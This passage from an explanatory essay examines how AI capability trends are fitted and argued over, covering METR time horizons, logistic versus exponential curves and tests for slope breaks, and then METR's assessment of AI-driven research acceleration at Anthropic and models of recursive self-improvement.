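| Actual | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | | |
| Curve A | 2 | 8 | 32 | 256 | −0.60 | 0.95 |
| Curve B | 12 | 16 | 32 | 128 | 0.98 | 0.62 |

Curve A fits better on the logarithmic axis, and curve B fits better on the plain one. A's 0.95 and B's 0.98 are based on different kinds of error, so they can't be compared directly.

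This mistake is easy to make because software usually fits an exponential as a straight line through the logarithms and reports R² on that scale, but fits a linear trend to the original values and reports R² in minutes. To compare the two fits, an analyst has to convert both sets of predictions to the same scale. For the six models above, the exponential has an R² of 0.97 in minutes and the line has 0.72. The line can't have an R² on the logarithmic scale because it predicts a horizon of minus 44 minutes for the first GPT-4, and a negative number has no logarithm.

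A high R² is also weak evidence for the exact shape of a curve when the data cover a very wide range. The horizons that Kwa and colleagues measured run from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, more than 3,000 times as long. Over that range, a model 50% above or below the trend barely affects R². R² can therefore be 0.96 even if the doubling time changed substantially.

### The dispute over METR's trend

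Kwa and colleagues fitted an exponential to 12 frontier models from 2019 to 2025 and found an R² of at least 0.96, whichever version of the data and method they used. Linear and hyperbolic curves fitted poorly. They decided against more flexible curves because these could easily overfit 12 points. They considered it essentially impossible to predict when a logistic curve would level off if growth had shown no signs of slowing. METR adds on its tracking page that small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

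Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's turning point, after which the time horizon, measured in minutes, grows more slowly, was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. They conclude that a plateau is at least as plausible as continued exponential growth.

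The logistic curve fitted the past data more closely, with a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential (mean squared errors of 27 and 340). But the logistic curve was fitted to minimise this squared error, whereas METR's exponential was fitted to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon. A five-minute error hardly matters for GPT-5, but it is 150 times GPT-2's entire horizon. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this difference in fitting makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested every curve on the same data they had fitted it to.

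Later models provide a better test. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. On METR's old tasks, o3 reached 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 reached 109 minutes in July, so the curve was probably near 100 minutes on 6 June and its ceiling near 200. Opus 4.5, which came out five days after the last model in the study, reached 289 minutes on the old tasks, though its interval (110 to 1,268 minutes) included the ceiling. But Opus 4.6 reached 719 minutes on the new tasks, with an interval that starts at about 300. The change of tasks can't explain this, because it raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives only about 310 minutes.

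The simple logistic forecast therefore failed within months. A logistic curve fitted to today's data would have a later turning point and a higher ceiling, which is the instability METR had warned about. Ge and colleagues say they only meant to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast themselves.

They also propose a more interesting model, which separates a language model's base ability from its reasoning, the skill of working through a problem in steps before answering:

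h = γ₁ · b(t) · (1 + γ₂ · r(t))

Here h is the time horizon, b is the base ability, and r is the reasoning ability, which is zero for models without reasoning training. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ determine how much each ability contributes. In the preferred version, b and r are both logistic curves, with fitted inflection points at 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, reasoning kept overall progress going as base ability levelled off, and exponential growth would continue only if another breakthrough of similar size followed.

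This version is harder to test because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, and by May the best models were already at the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis from February 2026, supports the claim that the past data are consistent with several growth shapes. It estimates task difficulty and model ability together, then tries four trends for ability: a straight line (which means exponential growth in the time horizon, because the ability scale is logarithmic), a quadratic, a power law, and a curve that levels off. All four predicted the test results about equally well, but their forecasts differ sharply. The levelling curve almost never reaches a horizon of one month, while the other three all eventually do.

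A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019 and that most of the alternatives would probably fit the earlier models badly. When the analyst added those models, the four trends still scored about equally well. The comparison may be a weak test of the trends, though, because each model gets its own adjustment above or below the trend. If the score leaves out one task result at a time, the model's results on other tasks still determine its estimated ability, so the shape of the trend hardly matters. Leaving out entire models, preferably the latest ones, would test the forecasts more directly.

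### Testing for a change of slope

Exponential growth can also speed up by switching to a shorter doubling time. On a logarithmic axis, this looks like two straight lines joined at an angle:

y = a + b·t + d·max(0, t − c)

Here y is the capability index or the logarithm of the time horizon. The slope is b until date c and b + d afterwards, so a d of zero means the slope did not change. To test for a change, an analyst fits the formula with and without d and checks whether including d reduces the errors by more than chance would explain. The *slope ratio*, which Anthropic reports for its own models, is the slope after c divided by the slope before it, (b + d)/b.

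Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* describes a break in the trend of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, 1.9 times as fast. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also finds a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

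In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI also tested several curves on data they hadn't been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration, compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward, in three of its four measures: the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. A pair of separate linear trends predicted these three best. This is better evidence than a close fit to past data, because an unnecessary second slope would usually make predictions worse.

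The date of the break is much less certain than its existence. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* reports a fit that puts the change in METR's data in February or March 2024, seven or eight months earlier than Epoch's date. If the earlier date is right, reasoning can't have caused the change, because OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model, o1-preview, until September 2024. Several models without built-in reasoning are also on the faster trend. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* notes that a real acceleration might be more gradual than a break at a single date.

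### METR's three doubling times

METR calculated doubling times for three periods, all ending with the newest models in its January table. For models from before 2023, the new estimate uses the old horizons because METR didn't retest those models.

| Period starts in | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
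| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The doubling time is shorter for periods that start later, as expected if growth has sped up. But the three figures aren't independent, because all three periods include the models from 2024 and 2025. The choice of tasks also has a large effect. Switching to new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, although most of the models were the same. METR's 95% interval for that doubling time on the new tasks is 107 to 161 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

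Growth rates measured over short periods are especially unreliable. From o3 to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled every 158 days, so an analyst who measured from April 2025 could have reported a slowdown. Extending the period by ten weeks to include Opus 4.6 shortens the doubling time to 115 days.

One new model has much less effect on a longer trend. Adding Opus 4.6 to the six models used earlier changes the fitted doubling time from 137 days to 132. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, makes the same point about the models of early 2026, and notes that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend for the 50% horizon but on or slightly below it for the 80% horizon. Doubling times are also close to earlier estimates in a later set of METR's results, with models up to April 2026. Poleg, in *Old/New*, reports about 188 days over the whole period and 129 days since 2023.

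### Choosing the break after seeing the data

Random noise puts some models above the trend and others below it. An analyst who searches for the date with the largest change of slope will tend to pick one where a few models below the trend come before a few above it. An ordinary significance test assumes that the analyst chose the date in advance, so it overstates the evidence for a change.

The economist Donald Andrews calculated the size of this effect in 1993. At a date chosen in advance, a change normally has to be about two standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. If the analyst searches the middle 70% of the data for the best date, the threshold in a standard case rises to about three standard errors, which chance would produce only about three times in 1,000 at a fixed date. His calculation assumes a large sample, so a test with a dozen models needs even more caution.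 It also doesn't cover other kinds of searching, such as trying several benchmarks and reporting the one with the clearest break.

Kwa and colleagues suspected a faster trend from 2024 but didn't claim to have established it. They noted that o3 was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), but they had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025. They left a formal test for a change of slope to future work.

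Models released after the acceleration was suggested provide fresh evidence. If the horizon had kept doubling every 207 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes in February 2025, Opus 4.5 would have reached about 150 minutes and Opus 4.6 about 190. METR's intervals for the two models start higher, at 170 and about 300 minutes. The starting value is uncertain too, so the test is imprecise, but it favours a real acceleration over an artefact of the dates chosen.

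The agreement between METR and Epoch is weaker evidence of acceleration than it looks. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* suggests that both accelerations could come from a shared measurement problem, because benchmarks and models influence each other. For example, if companies began to train their models mainly on programming and mathematics in 2024, scores on tests of those skills would rise faster even if progress in other areas didn't speed up.

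A real acceleration may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a large share of computing power and companies can no longer expand it so quickly. A commenter on the article sees signs of this in the 80% horizon, whose growth seemed to return to its earlier rate after o3, though growth in the 50% horizon did not slow. Many of METR's alternative methods lower the newest 50% horizons and raise the 80% ones, so some of this difference may come from the method.

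### How successive S-curves can imitate an exponential

A long exponential trend doesn't require any single technology to grow exponentially. Suppose that five technologies arrive two years apart, each following a logistic curve, and that each eventually contributes four times as much as the one before. Their ceilings are 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 units. Adding the five curves, with turning points at years 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 and a time scale of half a year, gives:

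| Year | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 3.3 | 14.2 | 57.3 | 212 | 336 | 341 |
| Growth over two years | | 4.3-fold | 4.0-fold | 3.7-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.0-fold |

The total grows roughly fourfold every two years until year 8, and an exponential fits it well. The slight slowing before year 8 would be hard to detect with errors as large as METR's. After year 8, growth almost stops because there is no sixth technology. Each technology arrives on a fixed schedule, so earlier progress does not feed into later progress. An exponential trend is therefore not enough to show that improvements compound.

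Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, fitted a sum of this kind to the history of AI:

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

For each wave i, aᵢ is its ceiling, mᵢ is the date of its fastest growth, and wᵢ is how spread out it is. In the fitted model, the current wave grew fastest around 2024 and is projected to fade around 2035 to 2040 unless a fundamental innovation starts another. The curve was fitted to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems and checked against counts such as AI papers. Those numbers can level off while the systems keep getting better, so the result doesn't show that ability will level off. Each extra wave also adds three parameters, which makes it easier to fit the past without improving the forecast.

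Ge and colleagues multiply their components instead of adding them, since reasoning depends on a good base model. They prove that a product of logistic curves with evenly spaced turning points grows exponentially at first and levels off after the last turning point. In between, its growth slows gradually. If three components each start by doubling once a year, their product at first doubles three times a year. That rate falls to about twice a year after the first component levels off and about once a year after the second, and the product stops growing after the third.

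METR's doubling times have become shorter, which this simple product doesn't explain by itself. The fitted model can match the change because reasoning contributes nothing until o1-preview and then adds a new source of growth. In that model, as in the sum of five curves, the trend continues only if new technologies keep arriving, and the earlier part of the curve can't show whether the next one will arrive.

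## How fast progress runs inside a laboratory that uses its own models

A company that trains AI models can use each model to help build the next. Outsiders see only the models it releases, so they can't easily tell how much this speeds up the work. With Anthropic's permission, METR's staff studied the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held about 15 interviews with key employees, and published their assessment on 5 November.

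According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, measures of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, headcounts, code counts, spending on AI agents and staff surveys. The interviews left out some particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic refused to provide data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR doesn't accept payment for its work, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

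### The measured acceleration

METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR also judged more broadly that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the confidence interval, presumably because it allows for doubts about the index as well as noise in the scores.

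Anthropic earlier estimated that its best models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, gained 13.6 index points a year. At 1.9 times that rate, the index would gain about 26 points a year. If each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to the same number of index points, the doubling time would also shorten by a factor of 1.9, for example from four months to just over two. The index would still rise in a straight line, only a steeper one, so a slope ratio of 1.9 doesn't mean that progress will keep speeding up.

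The acceleration is less clear in Anthropic's released models. thezvi accepts that, from these alone, one could argue for a one-time jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in the rate. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the old trend, but the later Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 1.0 above it. A single jump of 5.8 points in an otherwise normal year would bring that year's gain to 19.4 points, or 1.4 times the old rate, and the next year's gain could return to normal.

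The unreleased models make a single jump less plausible. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that training finished in July for what METR calls Model 2, in August to September for Model 3, and in September to October for Model 4. Anthropic had already reported a slope ratio of 1.7 in its technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

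Mixing released and unreleased models requires care with dates. Suppose an analyst dated older models by their release and new ones by the end of their training, two months before release. A year of ordinary growth would then appear to take ten months, giving a slope ratio of 1.2 even without acceleration.

Progress across the industry doesn't show a similar change, at least in released models. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose by about 15 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, which matches the rate since April 2024. Anthropic may have sped up while the industry's best models kept improving at the same rate, or it may have been catching up with OpenAI after a slow start. Several companies may also have accelerated but not yet released their newest models.

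### How much of it comes from AI

Measuring an acceleration doesn't show what caused it. Anthropic could have hired more researchers, bought more chips, found better training data or had a few good ideas.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Training compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain the acceleration only if it had started growing faster. If quadrupling training compute every year had produced all of the old 13.6 points a year, gaining 26 points a year would require compute to grow 14-fold every year. METR had the company's compute figures and could check whether their growth had sped up, but the public can't.

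This surprised some people who follow the subject closely. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and AI progress depends heavily on computing power. Without faster growth in compute, a substantial acceleration would require an enormous increase in something else. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi.

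METR's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The published evidence supports this only indirectly and does not establish the 80% figure. Faster growth in training compute has been ruled out as an explanation, staff report large benefits from AI, and METR found interviews and surveys consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since.

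The 80% refers to the increase in pace, and it's easy to misread. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7. Without this contribution, the pace would be about 1.2, so AI would be making the company's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. (The true figure would be a little higher if AI was already helping before October 2025.)

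This matters for comparing METR's estimate with Anthropic's own. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. A speed-up of 1.6 times would be consistent with that statement. METR, which had also seen a private version of the report and other unpublished data, nevertheless concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". It published a review of the report's section on automated research on the same day as the main assessment.

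Anthropic's employees told METR that most of the benefit comes from AI assistance rather than work AI does entirely on its own. When Claude assists, a researcher chooses a question, has Claude write and run the experiment, and decides what to try next. The researcher can get through many more experiments this way, even though Claude couldn't run the project alone. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

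METR (2026) had earlier objected, in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, that the company's argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating it completely. A threshold based only on whether AI can replace a researcher would miss a laboratory that does research twice as fast with all its researchers still at work.

### Why the figure could be too low or too high

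METR gives three reasons why it may have underestimated the acceleration, according to the summary reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. First, some growth rates have risen further in recent months, so an average over a whole year would understate the latest pace. Second, automating more research tasks could speed up progress again. Third, the index has sometimes grown less than the models' practical effects.

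METR says the figure could be lower because causes other than AI could explain more of the company's progress than METR allowed for. The index also concentrates on tasks with easily checked answers, and scores on these could rise faster than the ability to do research.

The last reason is that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would raise the slope ratio even if nothing special had happened since. If a normal pace would have been 20% faster than Anthropic's pace in those years, the same recent growth would give a ratio of 1.6 instead of 1.9. Anthropic was a young company in 2023, so the concern is reasonable. Comparing its recent pace with another company's would help, but no other company has given METR the same access for this purpose.

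### What readers can't check

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove any information that wasn't already public. METR kept the right to say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the findings depended on the removed material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

The public can therefore read METR's conclusions and part of the evidence for them, but not the analysis of what might limit future progress or METR's more detailed estimates of the acceleration. thezvi infers that the case based on AECI is only the part METR could publish and that a stronger case exists. METR says, however, that much of the unpublished evidence fits several explanations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would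 be ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said AI was speeding up the research, though it was hard to say by how much. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

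This is a real difficulty, because others could use a precise account of what speeds up AI research to speed up their own. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in secrecy, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, which would let someone besides METR examine the evidence without publishing it.

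McCandlish promised a further report within weeks, with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace of progress and its position under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures the company will take as its models become more capable. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", based on METR's report and the policy's wording.

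### Code and researchers' output

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026. That share alone doesn't determine how much Claude affected the pace of progress. If people wrote as much code as before and Claude's was all extra, the total would have grown more than fivefold. If Claude only replaced code that people would have written, the total wouldn't have changed, although people would have had more time for other work.

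The amount of code is more informative. Anthropic says that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this figure to estimate how much more a researcher gets done in total. In every model he tried, coding agents alone more than doubled that total.

A simple formula from economics shows why eight times the code could mean only about twice the research:

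research output = code^a × other work^(1 − a)

Here a is the importance of code, between 0 and 1. If a is one third and other work stays the same, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3), or 2, times the output. If a is one fifth, it gives about 1.5 times the output. This simplifies the reasoning and is not Kwa's own calculation.

The estimate also assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as before 2025. If Claude needs twice as many lines for the same job, the eightfold increase is only fourfold, and the gain falls to 1.6 times when *a* is one third. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but a second person did not. Even an accurate estimate would describe a researcher's output rather than the laboratory's progress, because researchers also need chips for their experiments.

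### How much faster staff think they work

In informal Slack polls at Anthropic, employees using the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express reports. That was double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought, and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

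For example, an employee who becomes 12 times as fast at half of the job, and no faster at the rest, will finish the whole job only 1.85 times as fast:

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) = 1.85

The other half might be meetings, waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next. So someone could truthfully answer "12 times" for one kind of work even if the overall gain is much smaller.

People may also disagree about what "productive" means. After Anthropic reported a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered one literal reading of the claim, that Anthropic would be just as happy if its technical staff lost their AI tools but could somehow do four hours of work in every hour. If that were true, the article says, powerful AI would probably arrive much sooner.

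The increase in speed can also differ from the increase in value, since AI makes it easy to do things that weren't worth doing before. An employee might produce ten charts in the time one used to take, but need only two of them. METR (2026) therefore asked about the two separately in its own survey, but warns that people have trouble answering complicated questions about quantities accurately.

METR has evidence that such estimates can be badly wrong. In a trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. Newer tools seem to speed people up, but METR has found that its trial method is no longer reliable, partly because many programmers are now reluctant to work without AI. The best way to check the polls has therefore become less useful, while the claims have grown larger.

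Anthropic's February risk report also relied on a staff survey. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its coarse questions and how they were framed.

### How much research AI can lead

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision, which is closer to a measure of autonomy. The company puts this share at under 1% for February 2026 and 26% for August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so errors in their judgment affect the result.

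The forecast from these two figures depends heavily on the scale used to extrapolate them. If the share keeps rising at the same rate in percentage points, Claude will lead half of the work by about February 2027. If the log-odds keep rising at the same rate instead, it should reach half by about October 2026. Todd, in an extrapolation quoted by thezvi, expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and thinks nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. Two figures are too few to show which curve is right, but employees were still telling METR in the autumn that assistance mattered more than autonomous work.

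The index also measures a share of the work, and some work matters more than other work. Claude could lead 90% of projects while people led the few that determined how good the next model was. According to McCandlish's post, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

OpenAI's agents had modest results on real research tasks, which is a reason not to assume that a doubled AECI growth rate means a doubled ability to do research. These results don't directly contradict METR's finding, because they come from a different company. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because, in his view, it hasn't published anything as detailed as OpenAI has.

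Finished research is a harder test than separate tasks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The original authors judged the agents' papers and rejected both. An attempt at one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result.

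Two papers are a tiny sample, and Anthropic's unreleased models may do better. Still, the result fits what Anthropic's employees described. An agent that can do all the engineering could save a researcher weeks, even if the researcher has to choose the experiments and notice when a result isn't convincing.

### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

If AI doubles the pace of research once, progress speeds up but may then hold steady at the new rate. Progress keeps accelerating on its own only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring the next improvement sooner, without faster growth in chips, staff or spending. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a model of this feedback in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which METR published in July 2026.

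The chain has several links. A more capable model does part of the research faster, which speeds up the research as a whole, but the next improvement may also need more research than the last. The time it takes is then

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × (increase in work needed / increase in research speed)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the last doubling of capability took four months and the next needs 1.6 times as much work. Suppose also that a doubling makes AI twice as fast at its part of the research, which takes up 60% of the time, and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole job then becomes 1/(0.4 + 0.6/2), or about 1.43, times as fast. The next doubling takes 4 × 1.6/1.43, or about 4.5 months, which is longer than the last one even though AI has made research 43% faster.

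The result changes with the share of research time that AI's part takes up:

| AI's share of research time | Increase in research speed | Time for next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 times | 5.4 months |
| 60% | 1.43 times | 4.5 months |
| 75% | 1.60 times | 4.0 months |
| 90% | 1.82 times | 3.5 months |
| 100% | 2.00 times | 3.2 months |

In this example, the feedback keeps progress accelerating only when AI's share is above 75%. Each doubling then takes less time than the last, which corresponds to p above 1 in the growth formula used earlier for rounds of self-improvement.

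Even if AI did 90% of the work, the acceleration wouldn't last unless AI also took over the rest. After the original four-month doubling, the next four would take 3.5, 3.3, 3.5 and 4.1 months. As AI speeds up its own part, the 10% that people do takes up a growing share of the total time and eventually limits the overall pace. It therefore matters whether AI begins to contribute autonomously at Anthropic, because assistance can double the pace but then leaves the people it assists as the bottleneck.

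Before METR published its assessment, Naam estimated that the feedback was 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. In the example, research would have to speed up by 60% with each doubling of capability to keep the pace constant. Under his estimate, it would speed up by only about 5 to 10%.

METR's report weakens the case that AI barely affects the pace of research, since it attributes most of a near-doubling in that pace to AI, but it doesn't refute Naam's estimate. Anthropic's compute kept growing throughout the period, even if its growth didn't speed up, so the data can't show how fast the company would have progressed on AI's contribution alone. The data also cover many months of capability gains, and a loop that gains 8% per doubling would reach 1.6 times the original research speed after about six doublings. So the pace could rise as much as METR estimates even if the loop were too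 weak to sustain itself.

If the slope of AECI kept rising without faster growth in compute or staff, that would be much stronger evidence against Naam. If the slope instead settled at about 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic would have made one large gain in productivity, and its progress would still depend on outside resources.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about language models, had argued before the report that friction would limit the feedback. A company can run thousands of copies of a model, but they compete for the same chips, repeat one another's work and wait for people to make decisions. METR's main evidence against this is that it saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. However, METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the assessment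 and isn't confident in its conclusion. Anthropic also removed the analysis, so Lambert can't check whether METR considered the kinds of friction he had in mind.
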